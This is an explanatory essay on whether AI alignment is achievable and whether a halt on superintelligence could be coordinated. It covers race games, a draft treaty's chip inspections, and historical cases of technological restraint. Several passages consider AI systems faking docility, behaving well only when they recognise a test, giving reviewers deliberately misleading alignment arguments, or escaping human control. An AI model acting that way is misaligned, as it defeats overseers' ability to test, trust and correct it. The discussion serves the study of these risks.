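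Researchers derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis, but the evidence for it was mostly that nobody had found a faster method. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing it about two years before it was disproved, and published them afterwards in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One reason was that many people had worked on the problem without success, which he noted was "not mathematical evidence". His co-blogger Lance Fortnow had discussed a stronger version of the hypothesis in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), writing that nobody could be completely confident of such assumptions, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them in the near future.

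Then AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like n × log log n ÷ √(log n), which eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Two more of Gasarch's favourite hardness assumptions were disproved the same month.

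The fact that many clever people have tried and failed to do something is weak evidence that it is impossible, and it is weaker still for alignment, which far fewer people have worked on. But it is still some evidence. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch recalls that people correctly "knew" for a long time that nobody could trisect an angle with ruler and compass, although they had no proof and no idea what a proof would look like.

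Disproving an impossibility claim can also make little practical difference. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do better. Fortnow adds that the results people derived from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) have lost their support but may still be true. Similarly, refuting an argument that alignment is impossible doesn't show that anyone can align AI, let alone in time.

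### Yudkowsky and Soares on why present methods will fail

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that building superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI would lead to human extinction. A future science of AI could in principle do better, so their claim doesn't depend on alignment being impossible.

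One argument that alignment is out of reach starts from the claim that developers make AI systems in a way that is closer to growing them than to designing them. Engineers write a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody writes the model's goals into it and, as Scher and colleagues put it, nobody can manually adjust the weights to give it a particular goal either. Developers can see that a model behaved well in training, but many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour. Some of those goals would lead to very different behaviour in a system with new options, such as escaping human control. A superintelligent AI might kill people without hating them, either to stop them from building a rival AI or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

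Scher and colleagues argue that if a model could overpower humanity, developers couldn't count on correcting it after it misbehaved, so their first attempt at aligning such a model has to succeed. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in models that capable. They add that developers haven't solved even much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers.

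This argument is serious but difficult to test. Even a sympathetic forum post, *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, criticizes the well-known accounts of the technical barriers as "eclectic lists" and says that people rarely state the principles behind them. Without those principles, it is hard to tell which experimental results should make anyone more or less worried.

Critics can accept that AI is grown and still doubt that this makes it uncontrollable. Farmers bred docile cattle for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was, which shows that people can sometimes shape a thing reliably without understanding its inner workings. The opacity of the weights therefore isn't enough to establish that AI can't be controlled. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cattle weren't clever enough to fake docility and an AI might be.

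A stronger reply is that developers can test for problems gradually. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, accepts that the first critical attempt has to go right but argues that developers can learn from earlier failures. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last. They can look for deception or power-seeking while the models are still too weak to do irreparable damage, try remedies, and check whether those that work on one model still work on the next.

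Yudkowsky and Soares's side can answer that the last step is different in kind. A model that can't take over can't show what it would do if it could, and a clever model may behave well because it recognises a test. So the disagreement is largely about how big the step is between the last model whose failure people could survive and the first whose failure they couldn't. Lessons from earlier models should mostly carry over if the step is small and developers have a year to study each model, but they may not if AI systems do the AI research themselves and produce several generations in a few months. The technical argument therefore depends partly on the social question of how fast companies choose to go, or governments let them go.

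A halt would have a similar problem, because if one hidden project built a misaligned superintelligence, there would be no second chance to enforce the halt.

The other main reply is that AI systems can do much of the alignment research themselves. This was easier to dismiss when models could barely do research. A model that can find an algorithm for 3-SAT that specialists had missed for decades might also find ideas about alignment that people have missed, and companies can run many copies of it at once. Developers would be relying on AI they can't yet trust to make AI trustworthy, but the AI doing the research doesn't have to be superintelligent, and people can check at least some of its work.

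How much AI can help with alignment depends on how easily people can check its work. The 3-SAT result came with a formal proof that computers could check line by line. There is no such check for the claim that a training method will still work on a system much smarter than any that exists. A model could give a mistaken or deliberately misleading argument for that claim, and reviewers might not notice. AI help is therefore most promising for the parts of alignment that allow clear tests, such as finding flaws in a monitoring system. It is least reassuring on whether lessons from weak models will hold for superintelligence, which is the question Yudkowsky and Soares's case mainly rests on.

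### Which kind of "intractable" each argument supports

The arguments support different senses of "intractable", and most of them support it for something narrower than alignment.

| Argument | Sense of "intractable" | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Impossible in principle | A verifier that works on every program |
| Population ethics theorems, as used by Eckersley | Impossible in principle | A complete ranking of outcomes that fits all of certain strong intuitions |
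| Nayebi's bounds | Intractable in practice | Agreement on very many objectives, or among very many agents |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No known plan; intractable in practice if their assumptions about time and testing are right | Aligning superintelligence with methods like today's |

Two of these arguments bear on what extra effort would achieve. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that lessons from weak models won't carry over to stronger ones, extra work on current models would add very little safety. Nayebi's analysis suggests that effort would achieve much more if it were aimed at a few critical objectives than at everything people value. None of the arguments is evidence that too few people are willing to work on alignment, which would have to be judged from staff and budgets.

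Whether alignment is impossible in principle or out of reach for now also matters for the social route. Scher and colleagues want a halt that lasts until researchers solve alignment, which makes sense only if they eventually can. If the strongest impossibility claims were true, a temporary halt would only postpone the danger, and governments would have to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence.

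## Arguments that coordination is impossible

People who call a halt impossible usually argue from incentives. Even if a halt would make everyone safer, each developer seems to gain by carrying on while the others stop, so they argue that nobody will keep a promise to stop. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this argument holds.

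### The race as a game

Suppose two developers of advanced AI each choose whether to race or hold back, and we score how good the outcome is for each developer on an invented scale. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 1. If both race, each gets 4.

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other holds back, and 4 instead of 1 if the other races. So both race and get 4, although both could have had 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone) is for both to race.

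Now suppose that if anyone races, a catastrophe occurs with probability p and each side loses 100. The catastrophe also harms a developer that holds back, so each side's expected payoff falls by 100 × p in every outcome except mutual restraint.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | Race alone | Left behind | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 1% if anyone races | 6 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
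| 5% if anyone races | 6 | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| 5% with one racer, 9% with two | 6 | 3 | −4 | −5 |

At 1 per cent, racing alone still yields more than joint restraint, 7 against 6. At 5 per cent, the best choice depends on the other developer. If the other holds back, restraint yields 6 and racing 3. If the other races, racing yields −1 and restraint −4, because the catastrophe may happen anyway and the developer that held back has also lost the race. The game now has two equilibria, and both developers prefer the one without a race. This is a trust dilemma, in which neither wants to race if the other holds back, but each may fear that the other will race.

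The change comes at p = 2%. Above that, a developer should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is greater than 3 ÷ (1 + 100p). This threshold is 50% when the risk is 5%, and about 27% when the risk is 10%. If a second racer also adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk, as in the last row, restraint is best whatever the other does, so there is no dilemma.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma much like the one in the first row to represent the reasoning of people who want their country to race. The paper rejects this model because it understates the dangers to the winner, which include losing control of the AI and provoking a rival into a preventive war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise concludes that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) argues that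 self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

The example can't show which game real developers are playing, because raising the loss from a catastrophe from 100 to 1,000 would move the turning point from 2 per cent to 0.2. Developers also act on their own estimates of the risk, not the true risk. If the turning point is 2 per cent and one developer puts the risk at 1 per cent and the other at 5, the first will race whatever the second does, so the second does best by racing too. Advocates of restraint therefore have to persuade the least worried of the serious competitors.

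### When the bad outcome is the only one

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, offers a general test for problems like this, with five conditions:

1. There are several independent actors, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more, whatever the others do.
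4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if nobody did.
5. Something makes an agreement hard to enforce, such as the lack of a world authority or of reliable monitoring.

If the third and fourth conditions hold and the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for everyone to race. Dasdan had the proof checked by computer, but it doesn't show that AI development meets the conditions. He argues informally that it plausibly does, and concedes that if the third condition fails, a universal race may still be an equilibrium but need not be the only one. Earlier versions of the paper also listed the persistence of the bad outcome as proved. The November 2026 version corrects this and calls persistence a hypothesis.

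The more dangerous AI is, the harder it is for Dasdan to show that a race is the only possible outcome. A developer that expects to win might prefer the race to mutual restraint, which would break his fourth condition. He replies mainly that a catastrophe would not spare the winner. But the risk of catastrophe also makes racing alone less attractive, which weakens the third condition. In the example, the fourth condition holds in every row, but the third fails once the risk passes 2 per cent.

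Even a true prisoner's dilemma doesn't have to end badly if the players meet repeatedly. Dasdan considers an arrangement in which everyone holds back until someone gets caught racing, after which everyone races for good. It works if, for every player,

G ÷ v ≤ ψ × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

where G is the gain from cheating once, v is what the player loses in each later round if cooperation collapses, ψ is the chance of catching a cheat, and δ (between 0 and 1) is how much the next round matters compared with this one. In the game without a catastrophe, G and v are both 2. If inspectors always catch cheats, δ has to be at least 0.5. If they catch half, it has to be about 0.67, and if they catch a tenth, about 0.91. Better verification makes up for impatience.

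The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* challenges the weakest assumption in the argument from repeated play, which is that cheaters can be punished in a later round. The first developer to pass some threshold of capability might gain a permanent lead, and might do so in secret. The essay then compares the worst regret each choice could bring. A country that pauses might end up permanently under a rival's power, while one that cheats risks only sanctions or a limited attack. The essay concludes that no rational actor can choose a pause, however dangerous superintelligence may be.

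The point about the last round is right, so threats of later punishment can't sustain a halt unless inspectors catch cheats before they finish. But the conclusion about danger doesn't follow because, as a commenter replied, a cheat whose AI escapes human control loses along with everyone else, so the worst regret of cheating is at least as bad as the worst regret of pausing. The essayist answered that this makes the prize a gamble but verification no easier. He also worried that the most reckless would be the first to break a pause, and he is right to worry, because the people who least believe in the danger have the most reason to cheat.

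### What racing does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would sacrifice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

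With maximum enmity (e = 1) and capability counting for about twice as much as safety (μ = 2), their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is unlikely to win when there are many teams.

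Knowing how rivals are doing also adds to the danger, because a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Rules that make companies disclose their capabilities but let them keep racing could therefore do harm. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

The model supports the claim that a race is dangerous, which advocates of a halt already believe, but it can't show that a race is unavoidable, because it never gives the teams the option of stopping together. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, reducing enmity and making agreements to escape the equilibrium.

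### Technological determinism

Amodei's remark that powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity had the transistor is an example of technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path that people can do little to change. The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism for it in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Countries and companies compete, and a technology that makes its users richer or stronger in war helps them defeat or outgrow those who refuse it, which pushes the others to copy it. Any one society may decline the technology, but over time the powerful societies will be those that adopted it.

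This kind of competition puts unusually strong pressure on AI development. Dasdan argues that almost every advance in civilian AI also has military uses, so a government that set aside its military reasons to race would still have economic ones.

But the mechanism needs competitors outside the agreement who can overtake those who hold back, and a halt that covered everyone able to build superintelligence would leave none. Dafoe also thought that determinism fits history better on a large scale than in detail. Superintelligence could be inevitable over a century and still avoidable for twenty years, which might be long enough for alignment research. So the argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a temporary halt.

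The number of people who have to cooperate is therefore crucial. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* sorted strategies by whether they need unanimous, majority or local cooperation. He thought unanimous strategies, which a single defector can ruin, were unworkable. Majority strategies, he thought, could sometimes work, given decades to build a movement. He preferred local strategies, which need only enough talent and money in one place to finish a particular task.

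One developer solving alignment isn't enough, because every developer of dangerous AI has to adopt the method, unless the first aligned system somehow protects the world from the rest. A halt also depends on other developers, but they don't all have to consent if a strong enough coalition can force the others to comply. The draft treaty relies on such a coalition, led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next competitor would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

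### The practical obstacles

Even governments that wanted a halt would need to know that the others were complying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, addresses each of the usual practical objections, some much better than others.

The draft answers the objection about verification better than it answers the others. Because software is easy to copy and hide, inspectors would monitor the chips. Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility. A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. Further training of existing models would have a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

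Inspectors would also need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. They could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They could require slow connections between chips, because training needs far more communication between chips than running a model does. Secure mechanisms inside the chips could eventually replace most visits, but Scher and colleagues expect the mechanisms to take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need physical access, or the chips would have to stay off.

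Secret projects are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The supply chain helps, since TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips and ASML makes all of the lithography machines needed to produce them. The draft also offers asylum to whistleblowers. But at the speeds it assumes, 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so a hidden cluster of 100 would need only about four months.

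A model of that size would not be superintelligent with the methods of 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin, but better algorithms would use it up. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After two years of such progress, 16 chips could do in 81 days what used to take them two years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate an improvement of about sixfold a year, which would cut the time to 20 days.

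The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching so few people is feasible, but according to the draft's commentary, a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice.

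Advances in AI have since made this problem worse. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once models could do so, inspectors would also have to monitor what people use them for, which is much harder. A model that can find a new 3-SAT algorithm unaided might also find better ways to train AI, and it would need no new training run first. A halt that begins now would have to control the use of existing models far more tightly than the draft does.

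The weakest part of the draft is enforcement against its two most important members, the United States and China. The coalition could use sanctions against a small country, then sabotage, and as a last resort air strikes on data centres. But a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected secret site, requires the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the rules.

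Scher and colleagues also expect the United States and China each to rely on their own spies, and the draft agreement lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence. Members would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another is bombing its data centres. The withdrawal rules would also be hard to enforce against the United States or China. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters.

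The halt would therefore depend on both powers continuing to want it. That may be enough in a trust dilemma, where neither power wants to race as long as it believes the other is holding back, and inspections help sustain that belief. It isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each power wants to race even if the other holds back, so the treaty would probably fail when it was most needed.

### "Near impossible" or easy?

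Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that rivalry between the great powers, weak institutions and the power of private companies have made cooperation on AI "near impossible". The United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights. International bodies mostly lack the means to enforce anything. Regulators also have far less money than the companies developing AI. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Chatham House thinks durable governance may emerge only in a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating.

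Most of this evidence is about what governments want and what their agencies can afford. It is good evidence that governments won't sign a treaty soon if nothing changes, but their preferences and budgets can change. A gap in expertise also matters less for some rules than for others. An agency needs highly skilled staff to judge whether a new model is safe, but fewer to count chips or check that a data centre has no power.

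The objection about China is more specific and more damaging. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, inspectors could demand copies of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If Chatham House is right, China would refuse. Negotiators could drop that clause and ban those training runs as well, which would make the treaty easier to verify, but countries would give up more by complying.

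Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan if the first unmistakable crisis is a superintelligence that nobody can stop. An earlier, smaller accident might frighten governments into acting, but they would then have little time to work out the details. Chatham House's forecast is therefore a reason to prepare treaties and inspection methods now, even if nobody will sign anything yet.

In *An easy coordination problem*, published in April, Grace (2026) doubts that the difficulty is real. Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk and run companies that build it. She asks whether a pause would really not happen if the four decided together that they wanted one. China's leader would have to agree too, but she asks what exactly the problem with that is, and whether the four have nothing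 he wants. She doesn't feel that these very capable people "are bringing their A game to this".

Her questions are useful because people often cite an "arms race" as the explanation without saying which step towards coordination would fail. The questions are strongest if the race is a trust dilemma, where a credible conversation among a few people could move everyone from the equilibrium of racing to the equilibrium of cooperating. As with alignment, the lack of success so far is weak evidence that coordination is impossible if the people who could make a deal have hardly tried.

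But some of her questions have answers. Chief executives depend on investors and boards who expect growth, and a company could replace one who stopped. Employees may be less of an obstacle, judging by the July 2026 statement *Pacing the frontier*, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) attributes to 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The four also don't control every serious competitor.

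People who believe the risk is large don't always want to stop. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In the simple game, a risk that high makes restraint the better choice for anyone at least moderately hopeful that others would join. Amodei still opposed a pause in November 2026. His positions are consistent if he believes that AI would be more dangerous in other hands, so that holding back would raise the risk. The simple game leaves this possibility out. Several leaders could each believe this about the others, and they would all keep racing despite being sincerely worried. A phone call wouldn't settle that disagreement, but evidence about how safely each company works might.

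Grace's case is stronger for a short pause than for a long halt. Five powerful people might be able to stop the largest training runs within weeks. To keep those runs stopped for decades, they would have to bind their successors and every new competitor able to afford such runs as training gets cheaper. That would require the inspectors and enforcement that Chatham House thinks governments won't accept.

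## Case histories of technological restraint

AI Impacts and the legal scholar Matthijs Maas have each collected cases in which people apparently turned down a valuable technology. If competition made restraint impossible, such cases would be hard to find. Some of them are impressive, but an unbuilt technology is good evidence of restraint only if somebody had a strong reason to build it, which is doubtful in many of these cases.

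### Two collections of cases

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it expects to lose money doesn't count. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading related work. They then picked a promising one and worked through a set of questions about it, including how much value people gave up and why.

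Jeffrey Heninger has completed three of these studies, on solar geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists eleven more candidates that the group hasn't investigated, including airships and fracking. Because the project looked specifically for cases of restraint, they can show that restraint is possible and how it works, but not how often it happens.

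Maas's survey, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), covers far more cases in much less detail. He sorts long delays by their apparent cause:

- Nobody saw the opportunity. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733.
- The law was unclear. For centuries, the English didn't pursue mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.
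- Culture favoured an alternative. Electric cars once sold as well in the United States as petrol cars, which buyers then came to see as more masculine.
- A government decided against the technology, as when Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years.
- Officials fought among themselves, which held up India's nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union's first long-range missiles.
- Earlier choices absorbed the money. Neural networks, the basis of today's AI, may have lost decades because hardware and funding favoured a rival approach.

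The shogunate's ban was restraint in the ordinary sense, but weavers who never thought of a flying shuttle weren't resisting anything.

Maas also lists technologies that people considered and then dropped. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think".

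The reasons in this second list are just as mixed. It includes nuclear-powered aircraft, whose abandonment Maas attributes to worries about risk and cost. Weinberg cited the same aircraft as a clear technical failure, and if he was right, abandoning them took little restraint.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Side effects, such as lower output from solar panels, might cost up to another $100 billion. Even with the least favourable of these figures, the benefit is about nine times the cost.

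No single actor would receive all of that benefit. Heninger estimated that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year, between a thousandth and a hundredth of the global figure. A coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply with levees. An oil company might gain slightly by protecting the market for its fuel, but it would risk a backlash in some of its most important markets.

Scientists did most of the resisting to geoengineering. In *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026), the climate scientist Jessica Wan says that geoengineering "has been pretty taboo for a long time" because people saw it as a way to deter efforts to cut emissions. Until 2006, researchers published only one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had passed 50.

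Opponents also stopped experiments. Heninger counted two attempts since 2010 to test the method outdoors, neither of which went ahead. Harvard researchers planned a flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test their equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, and Swedish environmental groups objected in an open letter, and about a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. British researchers called off the other experiment in 2012, partly because of a conflict of interest over a patent application.

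Opposition to geoengineering sustained itself because governments were unwilling to use it without outdoor tests of its risks, and opponents blocked those tests partly because nobody had shown that it was safe. Heninger thought this cycle explained the lack of deployment better than the absence of international rules did, since large countries often pursue their own interests when the law is uncertain.

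Nobody knows whether sunlight reflection works well enough to be tempting. Gruener (2026) wrote in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that, after six decades of research, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. In *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025) describe obstacles that simpler cost estimates leave out. The value of trillions of dollars applies only if the method works as its supporters hope.

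The restraint is also weakening. Figures from *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, by Geoengineering Monitor, which is critical of the technology, add up to about €127 million of new funding in 2025, roughly half of it from the British research agency ARIA. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the start-up hopes to sell to governments. But *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) describes many recent bills in US states to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment.

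### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is a better test because it plainly works. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from it, while other rich countries have rejected it or made new plants too expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) compares four such countries.

In the United States, the anti-nuclear movement grew after local protesters stopped a nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. It never won a national ban. Construction stopped because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while plants were already being built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger couldn't tell whether activists had intended this or whether the regulator just had no incentive to get plants built.

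He estimated the cost of this restraint by supposing that a fifth of American electricity came from nuclear power instead of coal, and that under better rules it would be $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour:

4 billion MWh × 20% × $20 = $16 billion a year

Cleaner air would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. These figures depend heavily on what the new plants would replace. If they replaced natural gas, the direct saving would be marginal and cleaner air would prevent about 2,000 early deaths a year.

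Germany and Italy gave up nuclear plants they had already built. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Angela Merkel's government decided to close all of Germany's reactors. Closing the first half added about $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, in avoided waste and accident risk, were worth about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and Italy had shut its four plants by 1990. When a later government tried to start again, 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan. France, by contrast, adopted its nuclear programme in the 1970s without a public or parliamentary debate.

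These sacrifices were real but affordable. Heninger's figure of $16 billion is about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity. Each country could also decide for itself, since Germany could give up nuclear power without France doing the same. It hardly mattered in this case if rivals carried on, whereas the arguments that coordination on AI is impossible are about what happens when they do.

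Writers also disagree about whether nuclear power was ever good enough. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that it failed to get much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, suggests restraint was part of the reason. Technologies usually get cheaper as people make more of them, and nuclear power did until about 1970. Then regulation and protest cut the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. If he is right, a technology's poor performance today doesn't prove there was no temptation to resist, because restraint may have held it back.

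### Vaccine challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate some people, give others a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a challenge trial, they deliberately infect the volunteers, so they need fewer people and less time. Researchers ran at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018, but none for a COVID-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several based on ordinary trials.

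AI Impacts estimates that this delay cost $1–10 trillion and led to 100,000 to a million deaths. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study which estimated that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. If each person who died lost about ten years of life, that would be 72,000 to 576,000 deaths, so the two estimates roughly agree. Both assume that earlier approval would have led to earlier vaccinations, which also depends on how fast factories can produce doses. In a debate in Cato Unbound (2021), Jessica Flanigan blamed excessive caution about challenge trials for much of the pandemic's severity, while Ben Bramble argued that the trials would have helped less than people supposed.

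The resistance came from medical ethics and the boards that enforce it. American law has required such boards since 1974, following scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors left Black men untreated for decades. A board that approves a trial can expect blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone blames it for the people who die waiting for a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks this asymmetry helps explain how regulators can refuse things worth billions of dollars. The regulators also faced little opposition from the vaccine makers. Pfizer and Moderna could expect to sell their doses whether approval came in December or two months earlier, so he doubts that much of the benefit of earlier approval would have gone to them.

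### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint because they work, and the state that builds them gets the main benefit. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might acquire them within a decade. Knox and Squassoni (2021) recount that the Defense Department's forecast that year was only eight more, for a total of twelve. Its officials expected cost, lack of military need, law, moral pressure and fear of the international reaction to hold other states back. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, fewer than even the lower forecast.

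Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says that they abandoned the majority. The lower figure matches a dataset by Philipp Bleek. According to Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, 31 countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one and ten acquired weapons. (Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 launches.)

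Whether "most" states gave up on nuclear weapons depends on where the count starts. Of the 31 states that explored the idea, 21, or about two-thirds, never got them. But only seven of the 17 that launched a programme failed, so a serious attempt was more likely than not to succeed. Most of the apparent restraint happened before states had invested much. That is discouraging for AI, since companies and governments are well past the stage of exploring the idea.

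The states without the bomb also lacked it for very different reasons. Iraq lost its programme through war and inspections, not through restraint. Five NATO countries have had American nuclear weapons on their soil, which *Not That Bad* (2023), a history of non-proliferation efforts, regards as against the spirit of the rules. These countries had less need for their own weapons because an ally offered protection.

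Other cases are more convincing. Sweden was able to build a nuclear bomb by the late 1950s but formally gave up the idea in 1968, after its leaders came to doubt that a small arsenal would deter anyone and the public turned against the bomb. South Africa built a small arsenal and destroyed it in 1991. According to NTI's *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection*, Brazil and Argentina abandoned their programmes before they accepted any binding limits, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union back to Russia.

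The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, perhaps too much for its first decades. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to "a white picket fence". It lacked effective verification, and states with active weapons programmes stayed outside it. Three of them, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, joined in the 1990s, after they had decided against nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

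### Biological weapons and the ozone layer

The most alarming failure of restraint involved biological weapons. The United States renounced them in 1969, when it already had nuclear weapons and doubted that it needed biological ones too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling, but it did not provide for inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir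 Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors thought the same, they were in something like a trust dilemma. The Americans had stopped, but without inspections they could not prove it convincingly.

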